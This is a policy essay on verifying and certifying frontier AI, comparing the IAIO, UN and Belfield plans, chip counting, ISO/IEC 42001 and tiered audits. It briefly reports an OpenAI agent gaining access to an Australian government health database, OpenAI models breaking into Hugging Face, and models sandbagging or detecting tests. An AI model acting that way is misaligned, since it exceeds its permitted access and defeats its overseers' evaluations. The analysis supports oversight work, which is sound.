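A hypothetical site with 20,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would perform about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations if it ran at 40 percent of capacity for 90 days. A developer that declared only one training run of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have to account for the remaining 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> or so.

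AI regulators don't yet have a check like treaty inspections. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations pose systemic risk, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to verify the figures developers report.

Under the testing rule, however, the size of a training run matters less than whether the developer tested the finished model. An inspector would need to know that the test results are genuine and that they belong to the model now in use. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the example of a tool that might verify that the model running on certain chips has passed specified evaluations. Amodo builds such tools, so it has an interest in the demand for them, but the claim to be verified is usefully narrow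 because it connects a certificate for one model to what a data centre is running.

Inspectors might verify this without seeing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Lawfare describes "privacy-preserving" computation, in which one party runs agreed code on its private data and another can confirm the result without seeing the data. For the testing rule, a developer would supply the model and an examiner would supply secret test questions, and both would see only the score. This would be a form of managed access for software. It could show that the score is genuine, but the outside auditors who evaluate models would still have to judge whether the test was any good.

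### Four plans compared

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, puts the duties on states. Each state would act as a "Prover", showing that it is complying, and as a "Verifier", checking the others. In the report's main scheme, states would install special-purpose verification devices in data centres and create a separate data centre that all sides have verified and that can run privacy-preserving computations.

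The researchers assumed difficult conditions, such as developers training large models across many small data centres and states using AI for military secrets. They still judged that states could verify compliance with rules for data centres after about five years of serious effort, though not today. They expected verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then. A state can already verify that others are using a shared pool of AI resources as agreed, because joint institutions give their members the necessary information.

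The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, from June 2025, gives private companies a larger role. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company renting out the chips would verify the notification before granting access, somewhat as banks check customers' identities under anti-money-laundering rules. The rule would at first cover only large training runs. It would work best for developers that rent their chips, since those with their own data centres would be checking themselves unless somebody else did it.

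Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would monitor firms and their facilities, whereas the organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 would certify states. Belfield calls the difference "more of a spectrum", since the agency would also help to align national rules. The agency would begin by comparing what companies publish with what they had promised. In time, inspectors might visit the largest data centres and check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. They would not need to see the models.

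*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 2026) considers commitments shared by the two leading AI powers and discusses how to turn broad goals into checkable claims. It groups the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Practical arrangements would still need research, testing and talks with authorities and companies.

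| Plan | Who is bound | Who or what inspectors check | What they may see | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | States | Data centres | Whether computations followed the rules, with private data protected | A few years of serious effort |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Developers and chip providers, under national or international rules | Notifications, chips and safety procedures | The facts needed to check a claim, with company secrets protected | Reporting is feasible now; experts disagree about hardware |
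| Belfield | Participating states, and firms through national rules | Firms, and later the largest data centres | Company documents, and chips or racks chosen at random | Documents first, site visits much later |
| Shih and colleagues | The United States and China, by shared commitments | Specific claims, by three kinds of method | Still to be agreed | Varies by method |

The plans differ most over China. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely, because of rivalry, Chinese objections to American chip export controls, and fears of espionage. Such an agency would be easier to set up, but it would leave out one of the states whose AI projects its members most want to know about. A US-China agreement would cover both countries, but they would need to trust each other more or use verification methods that rely less on trust.

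So far, the United States and China are discussing something much less intrusive than inspections. In September 2026 they agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Each side would depend on the other to report honestly.

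### Which methods are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 methods and found that those most needed to verify a treaty were the least developed. Cloud companies already keep records of which chips customers use and for how long. Where operators cooperated, software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. Nobody has shown that it would do as well when the operator had something to hide. Chips with built-in counters that a foreign inspector could trust would need 18 months to four years of further development, then about four years to become widespread.

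*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that the United States could introduce in about a year to verify where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Exporters, accredited private auditors or the Bureau of Industry and Security could do the checks. The bureau also escorts chemical inspectors around American plants. The paper suggests that these methods could later help monitor international agreements.

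One way to check a chip's location is to send it a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which gives an upper limit:

Greatest possible distance = speed of light × time for the reply ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a signal in 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres from the sender. Belfield says that a chip moved from Europe to China would answer "a few microseconds" later, but light travels only about 300 metres in a microsecond, so the real delay would be tens of milliseconds, which is easier to notice. The method can show that a chip is in roughly the right region but not what it is computing.

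The experts cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagree widely about more ambitious hardware. The most optimistic expect large-scale production after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think useful verification between states is impossible. The board also warns that the privacy features of today's chips are unlikely to withstand every attack by a state.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) suggests setting up an incomplete AI verification system early, with legal powers that let governments close the gaps once they have the political will. It argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of AI verification would be no worse than those that states have managed in nuclear arms control. The IAEA's history supports starting with an incomplete system. Its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research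 reactors and small power reactors, and the template for inspecting all of a state's peaceful nuclear material came more than a decade after the agency was founded in 1957.

### Models can be copied, but chips can be counted

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that nuclear material is physical and AI is software. If somebody steals plutonium, the next stocktaking should show less of it, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place and changes no inventory. Algorithms spread even more easily, since a researcher can carry an idea to another company.

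Belfield replies that this is true of a finished model but not of the process of making one. Training a frontier model requires enormous numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Few companies supply the chips, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board says one of them, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Belfield estimates that a useful register could begin with reports from just six companies.

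Although no treaty requires anyone to declare their AI chips, the count of them is already fairly good. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. The chips' locations are harder to establish, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covered only 15 percent of them. A nuclear inspector would not accept such gaps, but mandatory declarations and tracking from the factory should close a good part of them.

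Inspectors would learn less from even a complete count of AI chips than they do from a count of uranium. They can measure how highly enriched uranium is, and so how close it is to being usable in a bomb. An AI chip looks the same whether it is training a dangerous model, forecasting the weather or sitting idle. Inspectors therefore have to check how people use the chips as well as count them, and the methods for checking use need the most development.

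Counting chips could help enforce a limit on the size of training runs or a duty to declare them. It would help less with a stolen model, which can run on far fewer chips than its training required. It would also become less useful if developers learned to train equally dangerous models with far fewer chips, because inspectors would have many more sites to check.

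## The proposal to certify national AI regulators

In August 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". A state would earn a certificate by adopting agreed rules for AI developers and showing that it could enforce them. Certified states would restrict their trade in AI with uncertified states. The twelve co-authors came mostly from universities and research institutes, but two worked at Microsoft, which would have to follow the rules.

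The plan covers only civilian AI, not systems that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues argue that private companies do most of the leading work and that arms control is slow and often fails. In 2022, American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, while the US government invested about $3 billion. But a government could exploit the exemption by moving a risky project from civilian to military authority, and auditors who can't ask about military work might never learn of it.

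### What a certified state would have to do

The plan assumes that the leading AI states already regulate developers, through licences or something similar and through liability for harm. Their regulators would help other countries set up agencies of their own, and the IAIO would turn the shared rules into an international standard. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, a state would license three things:

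- models that take more than a set amount of computing to train, such as 10<sup>24</sup> operations
- the companies that train them
- data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 specialised chips

A developer that wants to train a model above the threshold first needs a company licence, for which it must show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past. Before training starts, it tells the national regulator what data, methods and hardware it will use. It can rent chips only from a licensed data centre, which may not serve unlicensed companies or projects. The regulator checks that the training took place on the declared hardware. The developer or an outside evaluator assesses the model's risks, and the regulator then controls how the developer releases the model and protects it from copying.

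The two thresholds fit together quite well. If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and the site uses 40 percent of its capacity, a data centre with 1,000 chips would reach the model threshold in:

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (1,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A developer might split the work among several smaller sites to avoid the rules. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators also consider how close together the chips are and how fast their connections are.

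The IAIO would check whether the state had put the standard into law and could reliably enforce it, probably by assessing results, as the FATF does. It would not issue any of these licences itself. The proposal sets no pass mark, which matters a great deal when market access depends on a certificate.

The organisation could begin without a treaty, because it would only issue findings, and penalties would come from national laws. It could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit, or a partnership between governments and private bodies. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Those states might not join otherwise, but they are also the ones that most need checking, and reserved seats would give them a large say over the organisation.

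Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure within six months of a global summit. They pointed out that 52 governments took about a month in 1944 to negotiate the convention that created ICAO. More than three years after the proposal, no such organisation exists for AI.

### How trade would enforce the standard

A certificate alone would not compel states to comply, so the plan makes market access depend on it. Certified states would admit AI products only if every state in the supply chain held a certificate. They would also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified states. A certificate would not entitle a state to buy chips, so the United States could still refuse to supply a certified rival.

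Governments already run joint export controls on missile technology and on nuclear, chemical and biological equipment. Members share information about sensitive sales, and a "no undercut" policy makes it harder for a buyer refused by one member to buy from another. This approach suits chips better than software, because chips are physical and few companies make the best ones. But it would not take away chips that an uncertified state already owns.

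Trade penalties usually suffer from a free-rider problem. Every government may want a rule-breaker punished but prefer that other countries bear the cost of lost trade. Trager and colleagues therefore propose an optional clause under which a state must write the trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. A state that went on trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate, so it would have a reason to enforce the rules as long as:

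Value of access to certified markets > cost of enforcing the restrictions

Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year from certified markets, $7 billion of it in one large market, and the restrictions cost it $4 billion. It has good reason to stay in the system. If the large market leaves, access is worth only $3 billion, so the country has a reason to leave too. Its departure would make membership less valuable for the remaining members. Trager and colleagues warn that the exit of a key state could set off a cascade that weakens or ends the agreement.

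They also say that requiring states to put enforcement provisions into domestic law has worked well in parts of shipping regulation. But a government can detain a ship in port more easily than it can seize software.

The clause also puts more pressure on the certifier. ICAO can give a country a poor score without grounding its airlines, because the FAA and the EU decide for themselves whether to do that. If the IAIO failed a state, every other member would have to restrict trade with that state. A powerful government would therefore have a strong reason to lobby the IAIO before it ruled, and the IAIO might pass a weak regulator to avoid a trade war.

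### A car designed with an uncertified model

Trager and colleagues describe the import ban in several ways. The narrowest version covers "relevant AI products". The broadest would require any AI involved in a product's development to come from a certified state, so the ban could apply to almost any product.

Engineers at a carmaker in a certified state might use a model from an uncertified state to design a lighter door hinge. They test the design, and the factory makes the hinge from ordinary steel. A customs officer in another country can weigh the hinge, measure it and test its strength, but can't tell from this whether AI helped to design it, let alone which model, because an engineer could have drawn the same hinge without AI.

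Trager and colleagues note that developers can mark digital files to show who owns them and whether anyone has altered them. Such a mark might survive in a car's design file but would not appear in the steel, so the importing country would have to rely on records of which AI models the carmaker and its suppliers had used, much as forestry auditors rely on invoices.

Forestry auditors have an advantage, however, because they can check a company's sales of certified wood against its purchases. A model can help design any number of hinges without being used up, so an auditor has no quantities to compare. An engineer who used an uncertified model for one afternoon might leave no evidence except an entry in a log held by the company that ran it.

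Long supply chains make this worse. Suppose the car has parts from 200 suppliers, each of which has a 99 percent chance of keeping an accurate record of its AI use. If their errors are independent, the chance that all the records are accurate is:

0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.13, or 13 percent

Honest suppliers would also have to pay for the record-keeping, while a dishonest one could simply leave out the uncertified model.

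The ban would be meant to put pressure on the untested model's home state. That could work, but it would hurt a carmaker in a country that had followed the rules. The ban also would not make the car any safer, and if the model can help somebody build a biological weapon, that danger remains whether or not another country admits the car.

A narrower ban would cover only uncertified models and services built directly on them. This would be easier to enforce because a regulator could fine the company that sells access or order cloud providers to stop hosting the model. It would still do little about models that anyone can download. The ban would also need a rule for models that one company trains in an uncertified state and another adapts in a certified one.

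An importing country also need not rely on the home state's certificate. It could apply its own rules to foreign developers, as the EU already does with its AI Act, and require evidence that a particular model had passed its tests. Market access would then depend on project certification, so a weak regulator in the home state would not shut out a careful developer.

### Whether trade law allows it

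Trager and colleagues think that import and export restrictions on AI are, at first sight, compatible with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It is debatable whether those rules cover AI at all. If they do, they allow governments to restrict trade where necessary to protect life or health, as long as the restriction is not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. They also contain exceptions for essential security interests.

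In a dispute, a WTO panel might consider how important the goal is, how much the restriction contributes to it, how severely it limits trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect AI controls to pass if they reduce risk and follow an international standard.

That is plausible for a ban on an untested model but less so for a ban on the car, which would contribute little to safety and has an obvious, less restrictive alternative in a ban on the model. Trager and colleagues say only that the exceptions can "arguably" cover production methods as well as products. The narrower ban is therefore easier to defend in law as well as to enforce.

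### The national regulator as a shield for secrets

Checking a frontier model can require access to its inner workings and the developer's training methods. International inspectors with that access could pass valuable techniques to rival countries, deliberately or by accident. Under the IAIO plan, only the national regulator would examine the company, acting as what Trager and colleagues call a "firewall" between the developer and the international organisation.

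Certifying national regulators would protect secrets better than international inspections of developers, which is a serious advantage, especially for the United States and China. It would not protect every secret, however, because the IAIO would need some technical knowledge to write good standards.

Suppose a company discovers how to train a model with a tenth of the usual computation. A model that used to take 10<sup>24</sup> operations now takes 10<sup>23</sup>, which puts it below the licensing threshold. The IAIO should lower the threshold, but it won't know to do so unless the company's home state reports the discovery, and even a hint that such a method exists could help competitors.

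Trager and colleagues offer partial solutions. A regulator could report how much computing power a model used and how well it performed, which would reveal the gain in efficiency but not the method. It could brief only the head of the IAIO and a few trusted staff, as governments have done when sharing intelligence with the IAEA. Or it could recommend a new threshold without explaining why, although other states might then suspect a commercial motive. Even with these options, Trager and colleagues expect frontier states to withhold some useful information.

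The national regulator would also be an attractive target for hackers, because it would hold sensitive information about every frontier developer in the country. Trager and colleagues include the theft of this information among the risks of their plan, and they suggest that a state with weak cybersecurity might be safer leaving the monitoring to the IAIO.

Rules that protect trade secrets can also hide a regulator's failures. If a regulator let a company release a model after a bad test result, it could withhold the file from the IAIO by claiming that the file contained trade secrets. An auditor who sees only the law, the budget and the number of staff would have no way to detect the failure.

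The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests a compromise. IAIO auditors could choose a few releases at random and read the test results at the regulator's office, while the regulator withheld details of how the company had trained the models. The results could be sensitive too, especially if they showed how to misuse a model, so the regulator might have to hide parts of them. But without some such access, the IAIO would be certifying the regulator largely on trust.

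### Sovereignty and choice of method

The plan would let each state decide how to meet the international standard. Trager and colleagues argue that this preserves national sovereignty and makes the system more practical, since countries have different laws and agencies.

The EU, for example, imposes duties on developers of systemic-risk models but doesn't require them to get a licence before training. The IAIO would have to decide whether those duties achieve as much as licensing. Insisting on licences would leave states little choice of method, but if the IAIO accepted any reasonable substitute, its auditors would have to compare very different systems, and governments could dispute their judgements.

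Auditors could instead judge national regulators by results, such as whether developers test their models properly before releasing them. To do so, they would need evidence about actual models, including files that a regulator may want to withhold. A standard that lets states choose their own methods therefore works best if auditors can see more of what happens inside the companies.

The argument from sovereignty is also stronger for large states than for small ones. No international inspector would enter a company against the will of its home state, and a large country might manage without a certificate. A small country whose companies depend on certified markets would have to accept the standard in practice. Trager and colleagues would give countries without frontier developers seats on the board, and so at least some influence over the standard.

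### Monitoring firms for states that ask

Many countries could not afford a regulator with the skills to examine advanced AI, so the IAIO could monitor companies for any home state that asked. Its staff would do the technical work, and the home state would impose any penalties. The proposal is therefore partly a hybrid, since the IAIO would certify only states but might also examine companies.

Sharing one team of experts should cost less than setting up dozens of small ones. The home state would also avoid paying to keep its staff up to date as the standards change. An outside examiner might also be more credible. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his agency's visits to lift inspections. He said a notice that the building's owner had checked the lift would be less reassuring.

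The service would probably not examine many frontier developers, because few small states have any. It could still be useful for examining data centres and companies that adapt existing models. Trager and colleagues note that a system built on a large model can have very different abilities from the original, so a country may need to check models it could not have trained.

The IAIO would have a conflict of interest when certifying a state whose companies it already monitors. If its own staff had missed a dangerous model, failing the state would mean admitting the mistake. The plan puts certification and monitoring in separate branches, which helps, but the same governing body might choose the staff of both. It would be safer to have outsiders repeat some of the monitoring, as in the Gujarat back-checks.

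Trager and colleagues also consider making company monitoring a condition of trade for some states. The IAIO or a leading AI state would then examine firms in countries that had not freely asked for it. They expect this to be controversial and worry that it would make the IAIO's certificate less valuable. Such a condition would also remove much of the difference between their plan and direct international monitoring of firms.

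### What governments asked for in late 2026

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is the original text of the September call for mandatory testing. In it, national leaders and the European Commission make separate requests to companies, governments and UN members.

Besides testing their models before release, companies should give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. UN members should consider a new institution that could write standards, "enable verification" and call governments together when models reach certain levels of ability.

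The request to companies implies checks on individual models, though the leaders didn't say who would make the tests mandatory. The request to UN members is vaguer, because an institution could "enable verification" by auditing governments, inspecting data centres, or just developing tools that states use to check each other.

The Finnish president's list of 21 September named 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. Stanciuc counted 21 a day later, and the list was still open. The United States and China were among the large AI powers that had not signed, and without them an institution would have little frontier AI development to verify.

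On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On the same day Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent, a model acting on its own, had gained access to a government database of health statistics. OpenAI is based outside Australia, so the incident shows why a government might want assurance about how another country supervises its AI developers.

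Company leaders asked the Council for more international checks. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. Both proposals focus on models, and neither requires an audit of national regulators.

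The United States opposed new international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that concern about AI was no reason "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). A year earlier, he had rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). In June 2026, another US official, Jacob Helberg, instead promoted partnerships among free-market economies (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

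The IAIO plan might address part of the American objection, since US officials would still supervise US companies. But Kratsios would probably still consider it global governance, because an international body would judge whether the American regulator was good enough, and other countries would make trade depend on its judgment.

Russia's representative said that each state should decide on its own controls, as 尚 and 谭 report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). China was more open to an international body. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. That doesn't mean China would accept auditors at its regulator or inspectors in its data centres.

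### Paris and Manchester

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signed in Paris on 9 November, gives the clearest division of work. It lists nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It does not list the United States, China, Google or Meta.

The signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Those authorities oversee the companies, and independent third parties evaluate the models, but nobody is assigned to check the authorities themselves. The arrangement combines domestic regulation with project certification, or at least with outside testing that could lead to it.

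The companies' promises are also rather weak. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, which lets a developer refuse. They commit more firmly to having a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would help outsiders compare developers.

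Two of the three published versions, the Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), list "verification" among the areas where signatories want immediate results. The third, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), leaves it out. Canada may simply have missed a late edit. None of the three assigns verification to an international body.

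Britain hopes to get a wider agreement through the G20, a group of major economies that it will chair in 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, announced this aim in September and presented Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

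The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Independent checks imply that someone outside the company would examine its models or procedures. The examiner could be a national institute, a private auditor or an international body.

The day before Burnham spoke, Britain's AI Security Institute warned him in a letter that there is no known way to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Independent checks could therefore show which tests a model had passed but could not guarantee that it was safe, and neither could a certificate for the model's home state.

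Britain is also working in the opposite order from the IAIO plan. Trager and colleagues expected leading states to regulate AI at home first and then agree on an international standard. The British government wants an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting might avoid a law that soon conflicts with the international rules, but it would leave an auditor of the British system with less to examine.

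| Proposal or position | Target it implies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| September call | Models, through independent evaluators | Whom a new UN institution would help to verify, and how |
| US position | No international target | How other countries would know that US developers are safe |
| Paris Declaration | Firms, under national authorities, and models, through independent evaluators | Who would check the national authorities |
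| Manchester Compact | Models or firms, through independent safety checks | Who would appoint the examiners, and what happens after a bad result |

None of these texts calls for jurisdictional certification. The Paris arrangement most clearly needs some kind of audit of states, because each national authority can set or recognise the standards for its own companies. A government that wanted to help its developers could approve an easy test, and an independent evaluator could then truthfully report that a model had passed it.

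## What certifying AI developers and models would take

An outside body could certify a developer's management system, its safety practices, or the properties of one model. A company may do well on one of these and badly on another. Companies can already get their management systems certified. Auditors have run limited pilot audits of frontier developers, and evaluators test some models before release, but neither yet measures a model against an internationally agreed standard.

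### Management systems

In December 2023 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two non-governmental bodies, published the standard ISO/IEC 42001. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI work. According to the think tank CEPA, a company must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) adds that an annex contains 38 controls under nine objectives, and that a certificate typically lasts three years, with annual audits.

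A company can meet these requirements even if its model is unsafe. Suppose a developer's procedure requires staff to test whether each model can help with cyberattacks and a director to sign the results. The auditor picks five releases and finds a test report and a signature for each. The developer has followed its procedure, even if the test was too weak to find anything. The standard doesn't specify which tests to run or what result should stop a release. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* says that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

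*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a certificate shows an organisation has a documented, audited process for handling AI risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. The standard still has some value for systems that act on their own, because a certified company must at least have considered a system's degree of autonomy in the required risk assessment.

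CEPA lists Amazon's cloud division, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the certificate holders. OpenAI is on the list although two of its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A certificate may also cover only part of a company. Google's covers its cloud platform, office software and the Gemini app, but doesn't mention the training of new models.

Private certifiers, not ISO, inspect companies. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets rules for these certifiers. It adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems and covers conflicts of interest, auditors' competence, how long an audit should take, and when to suspend a certificate. The British Standards Institution (BSI) describes this as a new certification market in *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025). In January 2026, Britain's national accreditor approved BSI as the first certifier under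 its scheme for ISO/IEC 42001.

Better auditors should make the certificates more reliable, but the certificates will still cover only management systems. A company that wants to put a mark of conformity on an AI product needs a separate product scheme under another standard, ISO/IEC 17065. That scheme can use the company's management-system certificate to avoid repeating checks.

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that the certificate doesn't settle whether a company complies with EU law either. In July 2026 Europe's standards bodies published a different standard, on quality management for providers of "high-risk" AI, the AI Act's term for sensitive uses such as hiring and policing. CEPA reports that companies following this standard will be presumed to comply with the law once the European Commission formally recognises it. Even then, following the standard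 would not show that a frontier model had passed the adversarial tests that Article 55 requires.

### A developer's safety practices

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a more thorough check, in which outside experts use a developer's unpublished information to verify its safety and security claims. Developers can audit themselves, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders don't find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

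The auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm without ever reaching the public. Staff may use a powerful model internally, or a thief may copy its weights. The proposal sets out four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they can detect | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
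|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Feasible, with early pilots done |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of a model's inner workings; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use and release decisions; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; practices that differ from policy | Early to mid-2026 |
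| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff; internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware samples and sites, which several independent teams inspect at short notice | Deliberate deception | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

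Under the testing rule, a level 1 auditor would run tests on the model but largely take the company's word for how it decided to release the model. A level 2 auditor would also rerun some of the company's own tests, read the record of the release decision and ask staff whether anyone had bypassed the rules. The level 2 auditor would then compare the tested model's statistical "signature" with that of the public model, in case the company had released a different version.

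Level 2 still depends on sampling. Suppose a developer made 40 release decisions in a year, including decisions to use models internally, and skipped the required tests twice. If the auditor examines 10 decisions at random, the chance of finding at least one of the two failures is:

1 − (30/40 × 29/39) ≈ 0.44, or 44 percent

If the developer leaves both decisions off the list, the chance is zero. Level 3 is meant to close this gap by letting auditors monitor computing use and watch major decisions as the developer makes them.

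*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Some of its co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as the non-profit METR, so they have an interest in more demand for audits. But they also propose rules that would constrain auditors, including disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. A supervisor, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

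### Tests of one model

Evaluators can test a model with three degrees of access. In "black-box" tests they send it prompts and read the answers. In "white-box" tests they examine its inner workings, and "grey-box" tests fall in between. The simplest black-box test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that computers can often mark. Adversarial tests require more skill, and a biologist or a security expert may need days to find a way round a model's defences.

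To test a model usefully before release, evaluators need the version the developer is about to release, with its safety filters both on and off. Testing without the filters shows what the model could do for someone who got round them, and testing with them shows how hard they are to get round. If the developer provides only the filtered version, a refusal may show that the filters worked that day but reveal little about how dangerous the model is without them.

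In the United States, a presidential order asks developers to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating such models, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Some secrecy makes sense, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to answer them. But a foreign regulator has no good reason to accept a result without knowing at least what the test measured.

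A good result also shows less than it may seem to. Suppose testers try 300 times to get a model to help with a cyberattack and fail every time. If each attempt had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives:

(1 − p)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The testers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 100 such attempts would succeed. If users made 100,000 similar attempts a month, up to 1,000 could still succeed. This estimate also assumes that users try the same things as the testers, but a determined attacker would look for something the testers had missed. A single successful attack is more conclusive, because it proves that the model can give the help.

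Evaluators also worry about "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it could, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Checking for this requires at least grey-box access. Evaluators also lack standard methods, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that this makes test results hard to verify or reproduce.

### Public or private auditors

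Stein and colleagues used their nine case studies to ask who should do this work. They chose sectors that the United States treats as critical infrastructure, preferring those with many patents because AI also changes quickly, and took a typical product or security system from each. The American cases were:

- aircraft safety
- radio devices
- cybersecurity for nuclear plants, for government contractors and for the power grid
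- companies' annual reports
- the risks of financial products
- medical software

The ninth case was the auditing of large online platforms in the EU.

The researchers scored each industry on "criticality", which combines the conditions that went with more public auditing (serious harm to outsiders, uncertain risks and sensitive information) with the cost of checking. They measured market concentration with the Herfindahl index:

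Herfindahl index = sum of the squares of all firms' market shares, in percent

Four firms with 25 percent each give 4 × 25<sup>2</sup> = 2,500, while 100 firms with 1 percent each give only 100.

Public bodies also did more of the auditing in concentrated industries. Public auditing is more practical there, because a government team can thoroughly examine the products of a few firms but not those of thousands. An auditor's independence matters more when criticality is high, because the people at risk don't choose the auditor and a leak could do serious damage.

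Frontier AI has few developers, and its risks are uncertain and possibly severe, so Stein and colleagues recommended that public bodies take part directly in grey-box and white-box tests for the most serious dangers. Private auditors could do most black-box tests and check governance and security, under public supervision. The researchers roughly estimated that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public staff.

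Nine cases can show a pattern but not its cause, and the measures were rough. For example, uncertainty about risks was measured partly by how many of an industry's ISO standards were unfinished. The argument from concentration shows that governments could audit frontier AI, but not that they would do it better than private firms. The argument from criticality is stronger because it gives a reason to want auditors who don't depend on developers for money.

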